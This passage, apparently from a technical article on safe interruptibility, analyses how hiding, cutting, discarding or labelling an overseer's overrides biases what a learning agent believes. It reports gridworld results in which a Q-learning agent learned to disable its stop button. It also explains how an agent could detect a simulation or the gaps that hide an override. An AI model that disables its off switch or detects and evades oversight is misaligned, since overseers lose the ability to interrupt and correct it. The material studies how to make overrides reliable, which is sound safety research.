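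Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts the future must start using its knowledge early, while it still relies heavily on its prior. If it then avoids an action, it never collects the evidence that might change its mind. It does not help for the overseer to let more attempts through, because AIXI may never make one. A designer would have to add exploration as well.

### An off switch that sometimes fails

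A reader objected that the schedule undermines the purpose of an off switch. If θₜ rises too fast, the agent learns a biased model of the world, and if it rises too slowly, the switch is unsafe. To learn what happens after someone presses the switch, the agent has to ignore it with a non-negligible probability, so nobody can rely on it in an emergency.

In reply to a related question about θ, Armstrong said he and Orseau were working on the problem. They had defined interruptibility in terms of convergence to optimal behaviour, which requires enough exploration and so rules out θ = 1. They also wanted interruptions to work in practice, so they made θ tend to 1. This explains the compromise but doesn't answer the objection, because a switch that still fails 7% of the time after a million steps is too unreliable to guard against a disaster that only has to happen once.

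The objection is much weaker where a failed interruption does little harm. A designer could use the schedule for a delivery robot's choice of route and guard actions that might kill someone with a switch that always works. The agent would never learn from experience what those actions do, so its beliefs about them would depend on its prior. This is acceptable if the switch will always be there. An overseer could also supply the missing experience by occasionally taking the robot across the bridge, as in proposals where a mentor explores on the agent's behalf.

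### Stochastic environments

The theorem covers only deterministic environments because its method eliminates a model after one wrong percept. When outcomes are random, a single percept rarely rules out a model. A failed crossing is possible under both G and D, and an agent that always used the first consistent model on its list might never abandon a false one. Lattimore and Hutter chose the deterministic class for simplicity. The restriction to computable environments lets the agent list them all, so the list is guaranteed to include the true one.

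Later agents do learn in stochastic environments. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration that Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in AIXI's full class of environments, whatever language defines its prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) analyses an agent that repeatedly draws an environment at random from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while. For any countable class of stochastic environments, the expected difference between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero.

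Kim and Lee study AIQI, an agent that explores at a constant rate and predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. They prove that in stochastic environments, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen distance ε of the optimal value, provided its settings suit that ε and its hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards its own behaviour produces.

These guarantees apply when the agent's own policy generates the history, so they may not hold for an agent with an overseer. Kim and Lee show that when another policy generates the history, AIQI learns which actions lead to the most reward if that policy chooses the later actions. AIQI can therefore stay far from optimal, even where AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same data.

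Wyeth's argument for self-reflective AIXI allows overrides in stochastic environments, but it requires every action to keep a fixed minimum probability. An interruption probability that tends to 1 violates this condition wherever the overseer keeps calling for an interruption. Extending Orseau and Armstrong's theorem to stochastic environments would require proving that enough exploratory runs escape interruption for statistical evidence to build up. In deterministic environments, one uninterrupted exploratory run is enough to eliminate a false model.

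## What happens when overridden steps are hidden from the agent?

An agent that never receives the percepts of overridden steps can still learn something from them, because the world keeps changing during those steps and the agent's model has to account for the state in which it regains control. The wrapper can either leave a gap in the agent's experience or fill it with invented percepts.

### Steps cut from the record

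Suppose each step of the delivery robot normally uses one unit of battery. The battery reads 10 when the robot tries to turn into a lane. The overseer takes over for five steps, and the wrapper records none of them. The next percept shows a battery reading of 5, so the history shows a turn that used five units. If the overseer does this on one attempt in five, the robot learns that the lane uses 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 units on average. It will then prefer a steeper lane that always uses 1.5 units.

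If the wrapper also deletes the attempted turn, the robot attributes the battery loss to another action. Suppose the robot had waited at the corner just before the turn, which took the battery from 11 to 10. If the wrapper updates the robot's latest percept before returning control, the wait appears to have taken the battery from 11 to 5. If it doesn't, the robot still has a reading of 10, and its next action appears to use six units.

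When the attempted turn stays in the record, the robot is learning this environment:

μ_cut(e | h a) = (1 − q) · μ(e | h a) + q · r(e | h a)

Here q is the probability that the overseer takes over after action a, and r gives the probability of each possible first percept after the overseer returns control. The overseer's behavior is again part of the environment, much as when the history lists intended actions. But the history now omits the rewards from the hidden steps, so the robot can judge an override only by the state in which it regains control. It has a reason to avoid overrides if the overseer returns it with an empty battery, and to seek them if the overseer recharges it first.

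Probability theory has studied such gaps for a long time. *On Non-Markovian Performance Models* (2020) defines a censored Markov chain as one watched only while it is in a chosen set of states. The sequence that remains is still a Markov chain. *GTH Algorithm, Censored Markov Chains, and RG-Factorization* (2021) credits the concept to Lévy and derives the new transition probabilities from the old ones. In matrix form they are

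T + U · (I + Q + Q² + …) · D

where T contains the moves between watched states, U the moves out of the watched set, Q the moves among unwatched states and D the returns. Suppose the robot leaves its depot and reaches the square with probability 0.8, and otherwise the overseer takes over. At each step the overseer then keeps control with probability 0.5, returns the robot to the depot with probability 0.3, or hands it back at the square with probability 0.2. An override therefore ends at the depot 60% of the time and at the square 40% of the time. In the robot's history, it reaches the square on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88% of attempts. On the other 12% it seems to have gone nowhere, although no such failure occurs in the world.

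### How a gap can rule out the truth

Suppose that every step in the true environment μ uses exactly one unit. Then μ gives a drop from 10 to 5 probability zero, so a single cut permanently reduces μ's weight to zero, even if the overseer leaves the next day. This can't happen when executed actions are recorded accurately, because μ gives positive probability to every percept it produces. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for their universal agent relies on this property, so it does not cover a wrapper that cuts steps.

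AIXI can recover because its class also contains environments that follow μ with a few listed exceptions. Specifying an exception in the first thousand steps takes about ten bits for its position and a few more for the new reading. If cuts are frequent, a general rule such as "this lane sometimes takes five units" is shorter than a list of exceptions, so it has more weight.

A learner copes better if it knows where the gaps are. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) studies models that infer an unseen state from a series of observations. It finds that unmarked gaps can alter a sequence considerably and that treating them naively may work poorly. Suppose a traffic light changes between red and green at every step. If three steps are hidden from the robot, it sees the same colour twice in a row. If it knows about the gap, it can work out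 that the light changed in the meantime. Otherwise it will conclude that the light sometimes fails to change.

### Clocks and other traces

Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that its operators interrupt for an hour every night at 2am. If the wrapper cuts this hour from the agent's history but the agent can see a clock, the time in that history jumps from 2am to 3am every night. A short program can describe that pattern, so AIXI would learn it quickly.

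A clock also helps the robot interpret the battery. Suppose overrides last between 1 and 20 steps, all equally likely, and the clock always advances by as many steps as the battery loses units. An environment in which the two jumps are independent gives each observed pair probability 1/400. An environment in which time passes unseen gives it 1/20, so each cut adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats in favour of missing time. The robot can then attribute the lost units to the missing steps and learn that the lane itself drains little battery.

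Moved shadows or a dried puddle provide similar evidence. None of these traces shows who was in control, since a robot that lost power for five minutes might find the same ones. A wrapper that resets the clock to hide the gap has started to supply false percepts.

### When a cut does no harm

Hiding overridden steps from the agent is harmless if the overseer returns the world to its state before the override, or if nothing changed that affects later percepts. Reloading a saved state in a video game emulator meets the first condition. The original bridge example meets the second because its mornings are independent.

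In the ice example, a wrapper that hides every icy morning still leaves only dry crossings in the history, so restoring the world does not remove the confounding. The overseer must also decide whether to override a step before seeing its outcome, because if the wrapper undid only failed crossings, the history would contain only successful ones.

### Moving the agent into a simulation

In 2017, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed a more elaborate way to hide overridden steps. When a human presses the stop button, the wrapper disconnects the agent's sensors and motors from the world and connects them to a simulation. The agent continues its task there and receives simulated rewards while the human steers the real machine. The agent can observe the button press, but the press appears to have no effect, so the agent has no reason to disable the button.

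A small gridworld experiment tested this with a Q-learning agent. The agent earned the most reward by staying in a blue cell, but a human could press a button and steer it away. The agent could also walk to the button and disable it.

| Set-up | Total reward | Did the agent learn to disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button, used only after training | 5,655 | no |
| Ordinary button, used during training | 9,945 | yes |
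| Simulation, with a phased return | 9,967 | no |
| Simulation, with an immediate return | 9,758 | no |

The agent's total reward of 9,967 was the theoretical maximum, even though the real machine spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back. The total is that high only because it includes simulated reward, so it measures what the agent received, not the useful work the machine did.

The last two rows differ in how the agent returns to the real world. With an immediate return, the agent is suddenly away from the blue cell and loses reward on the way back. This is the same as the battery problem, but with a jump in position instead of charge. In a variant where the button is one cell away from its original position and only the blue cell gives reward, the agent with an immediate return learned to disable the button every time.

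The phased return avoids the jump. The wrapper makes a copy of the agent that can act in the world but can't learn, while the original stays in the simulation. When the copy has brought the machine back to the blue cell, the wrapper deletes the copy and reconnects the original. The simulation and the real world then match, and the original never experiences the journey. With this procedure, the agent also left the button alone in the variant.

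Matching is easy in a gridworld with one source of reward, but a delivery robot would have to recharge its battery before reconnecting and could not undo the delivery of a parcel. Riedl and Harrison noted that the copy's policy must already be good enough to find the way back. They had no proof that the method always works, and assumed the agent cannot inspect or alter the circuits that switch it between worlds.

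### What a Bayes mixture learns from a wrong simulator

The posterior formula weights simulated percepts the same way as real ones. Suppose the bridge is damaged, so D is true, but the designer built the simulator for a good bridge. The overseer takes over on 60% of attempts, and the robot then experiences a simulated crossing that succeeds with probability 0.9. Over 50 attempts, the 20 real crossings typically provide about 27 nats of evidence for D, and the 30 simulated ones provide about 34 nats for G. The robot ends up with odds of about 1,200:1 in favor of G, even though the bridge is damaged.

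If the simulator were correct, the robot would reach the right conclusion but with too much confidence. Simulated crossings reflect only the designer's beliefs about the bridge, yet the robot gives each one as much weight as a real crossing.

With a wider class, the robot could learn the combined success rate of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, which is wrong for both the real bridge and the simulated one. To tell them apart, it needs a visible difference between them. Suppose simulated images lack the usual camera noise, and an environment with separate rules for noisy and clean images predicts better by 0.1 nats per step. If that environment takes 100 extra bits to describe, it overtakes the simpler one after about 700 steps. From then on, the robot can judge the real bridge by real crossings alone, but it can also tell when it is in the simulation, which defeats the purpose of hiding the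 override.

Crude substitutes for real percepts have also performed poorly in trained neural networks. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone crossing a 20-metre square among ten moving aircraft. The drone's network keeps a compressed memory of past observations because the destination is visible for only five steps in every 45. During overrides, the researchers passed on the real observations, froze them at their last value or masked them. Neither freezing nor masking reliably improved how the drone performed after it regained control. Clearing the memory at that point increased collisions, because it also erased useful information.

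Conrad and colleagues also separated an override's effect on memory from its effect on the drone's position. When they gave an uninterrupted drone the memory of an interrupted one, its collision rate rose by 4.6%. This suggests that an override's effect on what an agent remembers can cause harm even if the machine is in the right place. The network does not compute a posterior, so these results do not test the Bayesian calculations.

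### Agents whose stored history can change

A wrapper could also alter entries that the agent has already stored. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents whose memory is part of the environment, which can rewrite the whole history at any step. Their definitions distinguish several ways in which a history can look right:

- A history is *true* if it contains one action-percept pair for every step so far and each new version extends the previous one without changing it. Any other history is *counterfeit*.
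- It is *π-consistent* if its actions are those that the agent's policy π would have chosen, given the percepts in it.
- It is *watch-consistent* if it has as many entries as there have been steps, which an agent with a trustworthy watch could check.

The history in the battery example is counterfeit because it is missing entries. A history full of simulated percepts can still be true, because the definition requires only that no entries are missing or altered, wherever the percepts came from. Orseau and Ring's results on detecting counterfeits therefore do not help an agent detect Riedl and Harrison's simulation.

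Their first theorem is that an agent can prove some histories are counterfeit by finding an action in them that it would not have chosen. Hardened AIXI compares actions in a similar way. But the theorem assumes that the world receives the agent's own actions. If an overseer can override those actions, an accurate record of an override fails the same check. A mismatch therefore shows only that something interfered with either the action or the record.

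The check doesn't detect deleted steps, because the agent chose each remaining action based on the history it had at the time. The second theorem shows how extensive these undetected changes can be. For example, an environment can let the history grow by ten entries, delete the last five, change the final remaining percept and repeat. After 1,000 steps, the agent has about 500 entries and has failed to notice about 100 modifications. The wrapper that deletes the attempted turn and updates the preceding percept works in much the same way.

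A trustworthy watch would expose these deletions, so the environment would have to replace the missing entries with invented ones and predict which actions the agent would have chosen. Orseau and Ring argue informally that an environment could do this infinitely often to a reward-maximising agent such as AIXI, which in some environments stops exploring and becomes predictable. They expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be harder to deceive because it chooses actions that rule out false environments as quickly as possible. They argue that no environment can keep predicting these actions, so an environment could make only finitely many undetected modifications. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, since an environment might transform a real history into a consistent false one without predicting anything.

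This protection matters little against a real wrapper. The agents in the paper are uncomputable, but a real agent is a program. A wrapper with access to that program can run a copy on false percepts and store the actions it chooses. In a simulation the wrapper doesn't need a copy, because the agent itself chooses the actions. Randomising the policy would make the agent's choices harder to predict but would also weaken the check, since any action with positive probability could be genuine. Orseau and Ring leave open how a stochastic agent could verify its history.

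Their third theorem shows a problem with cuts in which the wrapper returns both the world and the history to their earlier state. A deterministic robot will then make the same choice again, and if the overseer always blocks that choice, the robot never gets any further. In Orseau and Ring's example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same content and rewards the agent only if it departs from its earlier action. A deterministic agent earns nothing, while one that chooses at random between two actions earns the reward about half the time. So if a wrapper undoes blocked attempts, either the agent must sometimes vary its choice or the wrapper must leave some trace of the attempt.

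Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false. It does not know how many steps have passed, so it has to consider every step at which an environment might have produced its current memory m. If the agent only predicts and takes no actions, they propose the probability

P(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ

The outer sum runs over deterministic environments q, and the inner sum runs over the steps t at which q produces m. The weights γₜ have a finite total Γ, so they can't be equal across infinitely many steps, and the agent has to favour some steps over others. An agent that acts also has to consider the actions it might have taken, and they suggest averaging over all possible action sequences. They conclude that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

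A wrapper that only cuts steps poses an easier problem. The percepts that remain are real, so the agent needs to consider only how many steps are missing at each point and what happened during them. In the battery example, if the robot knows that every step uses one unit, it can infer from the drop from 10 to 5 that five steps have passed.

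## What happens when overridden steps are discarded from the data?

If a wrapper discards a step, the agent still receives the percept but leaves it out when updating its beliefs. Whether this keeps the agent from learning about its overseer depends on how much the wrapper discards and when it decides to do so. Discarding a whole episode because of something that happened in it gives the agent a false picture of the world. Discarding a single step is safer, as long as the decision to discard it doesn't depend on its outcome.

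### Deleting whole episodes

Orseau and Armstrong support their warning about removing interrupted histories with a small Markov decision process. Each episode starts in state s₀, where the agent chooses action a or b. Action b brings a reward of 1/2 one step later. Action a leads to state s₁. From there, whatever the agent does, it moves to s₄ with a reward of 2/3 half the time and to s₃ with no reward otherwise. With a discount factor of γ, b is worth γ/2 and a is worth γ · ½ · ⅔ = γ/3, so the agent should choose b.

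Suppose that whenever the agent enters s₃, the overseer interrupts it and the wrapper deletes the whole episode. In every remaining episode with action a, the agent reached s₄, so it estimates that a is worth 2γ/3 and switches to a. It is then interrupted in half of its episodes, though it would never have been interrupted if it had kept choosing b.

The size of the error follows from a general formula. If an outcome o has probability P(o) and the wrapper keeps it with probability k(o), its share of the remaining data is

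P(o | kept) = P(o) · k(o) / Σ P(o′) · k(o′)

If k is the same for every outcome, it cancels, and the data set shrinks but stays accurate. If k varies with the outcome, the result is selection bias. Suppose the wrapper keeps every episode that passes through s₄ and deletes those that pass through s₃ with probability c. The apparent probability of reaching s₄ is then

½ / (½ + ½ · (1 − c)) = 1 / (2 − c)

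| Deletion probability c | Apparent probability of s₄ | Estimated value of a | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33γ | b |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44γ | b |
| 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.50γ | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.61γ | a |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67γ | a |

The agent makes the wrong choice whenever c is above 2/3. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, because γ multiplies the values of both actions and cancels, although the original description of the example suggests that it does.

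This bias remains even if some interruptions fail. At c = 0.9, the agent sees s₃ repeatedly, but its estimate still settles on 0.61γ. Making interruptions more reliable over time worsens the bias, because c then rises towards 1.

A Bayesian agent makes the same mistake. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true environment and to a rival in which a always leads to s₄. At c = 1, each remaining episode with action a doubles the odds in favor of the rival, so after 20 of them the odds are about a million to one. Every remaining percept is ordinary under the true environment, unlike the sudden drop in the battery example. The true environment loses weight only because the disappointing episodes were discarded.

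### Discarding only the overridden step

In the example, the move from s₁ to s₃ is the world's response to an action the agent took itself. The overseer changes only what happens next. A narrower rule therefore leaves the percept that follows each overridden action out of the posterior and counts all the others:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · Π ν(eₜ | hₜ aₜ), over the steps t without an override

Here hₜ is the full history before step t, including any overridden steps. Under this rule, half of the agent's moves from s₁ lead to s₃, as they do in the world, so the bias disappears. The agent still has no evidence about what would follow s₃ without an interruption.

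The rule is sound if the overseer decides before the percept occurs, using only the recorded history, the intended action and independent chance. Given the history and the executed action, the percept then has probability μ(eₜ | hₜ aₜ) whether or not there was an override. For a rival environment ν, the expected factor by which a counted step multiplies the odds against μ is

Σ μ(e | h a) · [ ν(e | h a) / μ(e | h a) ] ≤ 1

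where the sum runs over the percepts that μ allows. A product of such factors does not grow on average, and a standard inequality limits how often it can grow by chance. The probability that the evidence for ν over μ ever reaches 1,000:1 is at most one in 1,000, however long the agent runs and however often the overseer intervenes.

If the executed actions are on record, though, the same argument shows that the omitted percepts would have been good evidence too, so discarding them loses data without removing any bias. In the original bridge example the loss doesn't matter, because road trips provide no information about the bridge. But suppose the robot is also unsure whether the road succeeds with probability 0.3 or 0.6, and it always intends to take the bridge, so all its road trips are overrides. Over 50 mornings, the 30 expected road trips would supply about 5.5 nats of evidence for the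 true value, 0.3, moving the odds from 1:1 to about 250:1. If the wrapper discards those trips, the odds stay at 1:1.

Discarding is more useful when the history omits the executed action or records the wrong one. An operator with a joystick, for example, might steer the robot in ways that its list of actions cannot express. The posterior formula would then compare the percept with a prediction for some other action. Leaving out that step's factor avoids this comparison, but the bad entry remains in the history and can still distort predictions for later steps.

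The timing of interruptions can also bias the data. Suppose the bridge is damaged, and an operator presses the button as soon as a crossing starts to go wrong. In 90% of failures she is quick enough, and the wrapper discards the crossing. The recorded success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71. Each remaining crossing adds an average of about 0.48 nats in favour of a good bridge, so ten of them typically give odds of more than 100:1 for the wrong hypothesis. The wrapper can avoid this by applying the button press from the next step onwards and keeping the percept that prompted it.

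Discarding does nothing about confounding, because the crossings that remain in the ice example all took place on dry mornings.

### When the reason for missing data does not matter

Statisticians faced the same question with surveys and clinical trials, where people fail to answer or drop out. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that caused the gaps. The data must be missing at random, and the parameter of the missing-data process must be "distinct" from the parameter of interest. *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* (Little, Rubin and Zangeneh, 2017) explains that the first condition means that, given the observed data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The second means that the prior treats the two sets of parameters as independent.

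Deleting whole episodes breaks the first condition, because the wrapper deletes an episode for passing through s₃ and so also deletes the record that it did. The operator with the late button breaks this condition too. The inspector from the earlier example breaks the second condition, since his override rate depends on the quality of the bridge, but the only harm is that the robot misses the evidence in his decisions.

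A discarded percept stays in the history, unlike Rubin's missing values, which are absent, so that a Bayesian has to average over what they might have been. This gives the overseer more freedom in choosing when to override. Suppose a road trip drains the battery, and the overseer tends to override a robot with a low charge. These overrides are harmless if the battery reading stays available as context. If the wrapper also removed the reading, the counted steps would come mostly from mornings with a full battery, and the robot could not correct for that.

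Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, apply the distinction to reinforcement learning. They use data collected by one policy, in which some trajectories end early, to estimate how well another policy would perform. They prove that an estimator that uses only the observed steps is consistent if the data are missing at random, but can be biased otherwise.

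In one of their simulations, a high reward made a trajectory more likely to break off at that same step, so good outcomes were under-represented. With 500 trajectories of up to ten steps, the simple estimator was too low by 0.60 on average. When the chance of breaking off depended instead on the previous reward, which was recorded, the average error was only 0.03. Doubling the number of trajectories left the bias at about 0.61 but narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 90% to 82%. An overseer who steps in when things go badly would cause the opposite error, making the policy look too good.

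Wang and colleagues correct the bias with inverse probability weighting, which divides the contribution of each observed step by the probability of observing it. In the example with s₃, an episode that is kept despite a 0.9 probability of deletion would count ten times, which restores the true proportions. The method cut the average error in the simulations to about 0.02. Wang and colleagues also artificially removed steps from 4,490 complete records of sepsis patients. For a policy fitted to the doctors' decisions, the estimated value was 1.08 with the complete data. With the incomplete data, it was 0.50 using the simple estimator and 0.99 using the weighted one.

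Choosing the weights requires knowing how the data came to be missing, and the observed data alone cannot show whether values are missing at random. A wrapper's designer is better placed than a hospital because the discarded percepts did arrive, so the designer can count how often the wrapper dropped each outcome. But a designer who has those percepts and trusts them could count them as evidence instead of reweighting the rest. Weighting also fails if the wrapper deletes every episode that passes through s₃, since none remains to receive a larger weight.

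### Reweighting interrupted episodes

A designer could also keep every episode and correct for the overseer's influence on the actions. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, analyses this alternative. A Monte Carlo agent estimates the value of an action by averaging the total reward that followed it in past episodes. To estimate what its base policy π would earn when interruptions have turned it into a different policy ρ, it multiplies each total by a weight:

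w = Π π(aₖ | sₖ) / ρ(aₖ | sₖ)

The product runs over the later steps of the episode. An episode full of actions that the overseer rarely allows gets a large weight because it represents many episodes that the overseer prevented.

Armstrong proves that the estimate can fail to converge even if the agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often. In his example, the base policy picks at random between a reward of −1 and a reward of −3, so its true value is −2. In episode n, an interruption forces the −3 with probability 1 − 1/(n log n). The agent then gets the −1 fewer than twice, on average, in the first million episodes, but it never stops getting −1s. Each episode with a −1 has a weight of n log n, which swamps everything the agent has learned so far. If the agent divides by the number of episodes, its estimate falls to roughly −log n. If it divides by the sum of the weights, the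 estimate jumps to nearly −1.

Slower schedules avoid this. If the agent follows its base policy with probability 1/log n at each state, independently of the other states, both versions of the estimate converge to the correct value, provided the base policy can reach every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong use the same kind of logarithmic schedule for their universal agent.

Weighting episodes can fail when interruptions are not independent. Armstrong describes an overseer who interrupts at exactly one of two places in each episode, chosen at random. The agent could earn a reward of 1 at each place, but it never experiences a total of 2, and no weighting of the episodes it does experience can correct for this. An agent that learns a model of single steps can still learn both rewards, because it passes each place without interruption in some episodes. It can then add them up if it assumes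 that the places do not affect each other.

### Several agents learning at once

Unlike in the cases so far, overridden steps may need to be discarded when there are several agents, even if executed actions are on record, because each agent may know its own executed action but not the others'. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers independent learners, which observe the state of the whole system but learn values only for their own actions. In its example, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a reward if the choices match. Suppose B, left alone, chooses each number half the time, but an operator forces it to choose 1 on half of all steps. When A chooses 0, it then succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%, so the interruptions of B have become part of A's environment.

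The proposed remedy is to signal to every agent, at the end of each step, whether an overseer interrupted any of them. Each agent then ignores every interrupted step. On the remaining steps B chooses freely, and A's success rate returns to 50%.

The paper proves that this rule achieves what it calls dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two parts:

- Every action must still occur infinitely often in every state, even as the probability of interruption tends to 1.
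- Given the current estimates, the state and the action, the distribution of an agent's next update must not depend on how often overseers interrupt.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, all visible to the agents, and a sufficiently slow schedule of exploration and interruption. It also requires an update rule that doesn't depend on the interruptions. Q-learning has such a rule, but standard Sarsa does not, because it learns from the next action the agent takes, which may be an override.

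The central step of the proof is that, given the state and everyone's actions, an interruption carries no information about the reward or the next state. This holds because the overseers intervene in the choice of actions, before the environment produces a reward and next state. If they could mark a step as interrupted because of the state it led to, deleting those steps would make that state look unreachable, as in the paper's example with s₃. A must also be able to see the state, because a forced move by B can change it for many steps afterwards.

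The share of steps discarded grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents each face an independent 20% chance of interruption at each step, only about 11% of steps have no interruptions and can be kept.

The guarantee covers only single updates, so interruptions can still influence which behaviour the agents end up learning. Interruptions push the agents into some states more often than others, and if several stable patterns of behaviour are possible, this may make one of them more likely. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also predicts that neural networks will overfit to the states that overseers push the agents into. It suggests training more often on steps that come long after the last interruption. This is a milder form of discarding, and it meets the timing condition because the time since the last interruption is fixed before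 the percept arrives.

### Cut-off answers in language-model training

The error in the s₃ example has reappeared in a form of reinforcement learning used to train large language models. The model writes an answer, called a rollout, and a program scores it. A length limit cuts off long answers, like an overseer who always interrupts at the same point. Scores for unfinished answers are noisy, so engineers often discard those answers.

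Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EasyPPO* using PPO, a common algorithm that trains an actor network to write answers and a critic network to predict their scores. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. When they discarded unfinished answers from both networks' training, the average score of the finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100% and the overall score stayed low. When they did the same in a mathematics task, the share of unfinished answers also rose and the overall score fell.

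Zhou and colleagues explain this with the same selection formula. When unfinished answers are discarded, the critic learns the expected score of finished answers, and training improves that instead of the expected score over all answers. Suppose short answers always finish and score 0.5 on average, while long ones finish 10% of the time, scoring 0.9 if they do and 0 otherwise. Long answers average 0.09 overall but 0.9 in the filtered data, which makes them look better than short ones. The derivation treats a whole answer as a single action and assumes a perfectly accurate critic. Zhou and colleagues note that the exact result need not hold token by token, but the training runs moved in the direction it predicts.

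Discarding nothing also went badly, and the score collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three options left unfinished answers out of the actor's training but kept them in the critic's. The critic then predicts the true average score, including the points lost by running out of space, and this restores the actor's incentive to finish. Training was still somewhat unstable, with a late spike in unfinished answers and a drop in the score.

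Losing data can be enough to stop learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes a run in which many good answers were long and regularly hit the limit. Discarding them removed most of each batch. The algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, and too few attempts remained to provide them, so the reward stopped improving. The cause was not visible in the training loss. The recommended fix was to raise the limit so that good answers could finish.

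Cutting answers short does no such harm if the cut-off point does not depend on their content. *PS-PPO* (2026) draws a random cut-off point for each answer and trains only on the part before it. It divides each remaining token's contribution by the known probability that the cut-off falls at or after that token, so the update, averaged over the random cut-offs, equals the one from complete answers.

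The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking whether training still optimizes the intended objective after any such change. It singles out selecting finished answers by their scores, which makes inclusion depend on the same signal the model learns from. It also warns against permanently removing a problem from training, because nobody will notice if the model later gets worse at it. An overseen agent faces a similar risk if its wrapper permanently excludes a situation in which overrides used to be common.

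Instead of deleting an episode that stops early or counting it as a failure, one can estimate how it would have ended. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robots on handling tasks in which some attempts end in a manual time-out. Counting these attempts as failures underestimates the robot, which might have succeeded with more time. The method estimates the value of each state from part of the data, then uses those estimates in place of the missing endings. A Bayesian agent can do the same with its environment model by learning from every step up to the override and predicting how the episode would have continued from there.

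## What happens when overridden steps are labelled?

A labelled history records each step's intended action, the action the wrapper executed, whether the overseer intervened, and the percept. From this record the robot can separately estimate how the world works and how often the overseer intervenes, but it still can't see why the overseer intervened.

### The full record in the bridge example

Suppose the robot attempts the bridge on 50 mornings. The overseer sends it by road on 30 of them, and each of these carries a label. The other 20 attempts become crossings, of which 18 succeed. Of the 30 road trips, 9 succeed. If q is the override rate, p the success rate of the bridge and r that of the road, the whole record has probability

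q³⁰ (1 − q)²⁰ · p¹⁸ (1 − p)² · r⁹ (1 − r)²¹

Each unknown rate has its own factors, so if the prior treats the three rates as independent, the posterior does too. If the robot starts with a uniform prior on each rate, its estimate for something that happened k times in n trials is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 31/52 ≈ 0.60 for the override rate, 19/22 ≈ 0.86 for the bridge and 10/32 ≈ 0.31 for the road. The first two estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

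The robot can now predict that an attempt has a 0.54 probability of success with the overseer and 0.86 without. If it recorded only its intended actions, the record would show 27 successes in 50 attempts, which a mediocre bridge with no overseer would explain equally well.

The label adds information even when the record already holds both actions, because an overseer can take over and choose the action the robot had intended, as can happen under Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator. The two actions then match, and only the label shows that the overseer was in control. This matters if the overseer drives the road better than the robot, because the labels let the robot keep a separate success rate for each driver.

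### Predicting the label or conditioning on it

Whether the robot learns anything about its overseer depends on where the wrapper writes the label. If the label ℓ and the executed action a′ are part of the percept, every hypothesis has to predict them:

P(a′, ℓ, e | h, a) = f(a′, ℓ | h, a) · ν(e | h, a′)

Here f is the override rule, extended to cover the label. The posterior includes a factor of f for every step, so hypotheses that predict the overrides well gain weight. The 30 labels thus move the robot's estimate of the override rate to 0.60.

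The wrapper can instead include the label and the executed action in the input, next to the intended action. The hypotheses then condition on both and predict only e, so the factor f disappears from the posterior. The robot's estimate for the bridge is still 0.86, but its estimate of the override rate stays at 0.5, the mean of its prior, however many overrides it experiences. To plan ahead, it needs some other assumption about future overrides.

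Roboticists already train models of overseers from such labels. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes two examples. HG-DAgger learns from a human driver's takeovers and uses the states where they happened to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained policy can flag similar states by itself. AIM learns an approximation of the human's rule for intervening, and asks for help when its action seems likely to deviate from the expert's. Its developers tested it in simulated driving and grid-world navigation.

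If the robot predicts the labels and its prior links frequent overrides to a damaged bridge, it treats random overrides as evidence of damage, as happened with the joint mixture. If it only conditions on the labels, a wrong idea of the overseer can't distort its model of the bridge, but it also learns nothing from an inspector whose decisions depend on the bridge's condition.

### What the label leaves out

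Labelling overridden steps does not remove confounding. In the ice example, 100 attempts at the bridge typically produce 50 labelled road trips and 50 crossings, 45 of them successful. The robot estimates the override rate at 0.50 and the bridge's success rate at 46/52 ≈ 0.88, but without the overseer it would succeed on only half of its crossings.

As with the joint mixture, hypotheses with and without ice fit this record equally well, so the robot cannot use the labels to choose between them. The labels do show how much information the robot is missing, because half of its attempts ended without a crossing. The robot needs that share to calculate the limits of 0.45 and 0.95 on the unsupervised success rate.

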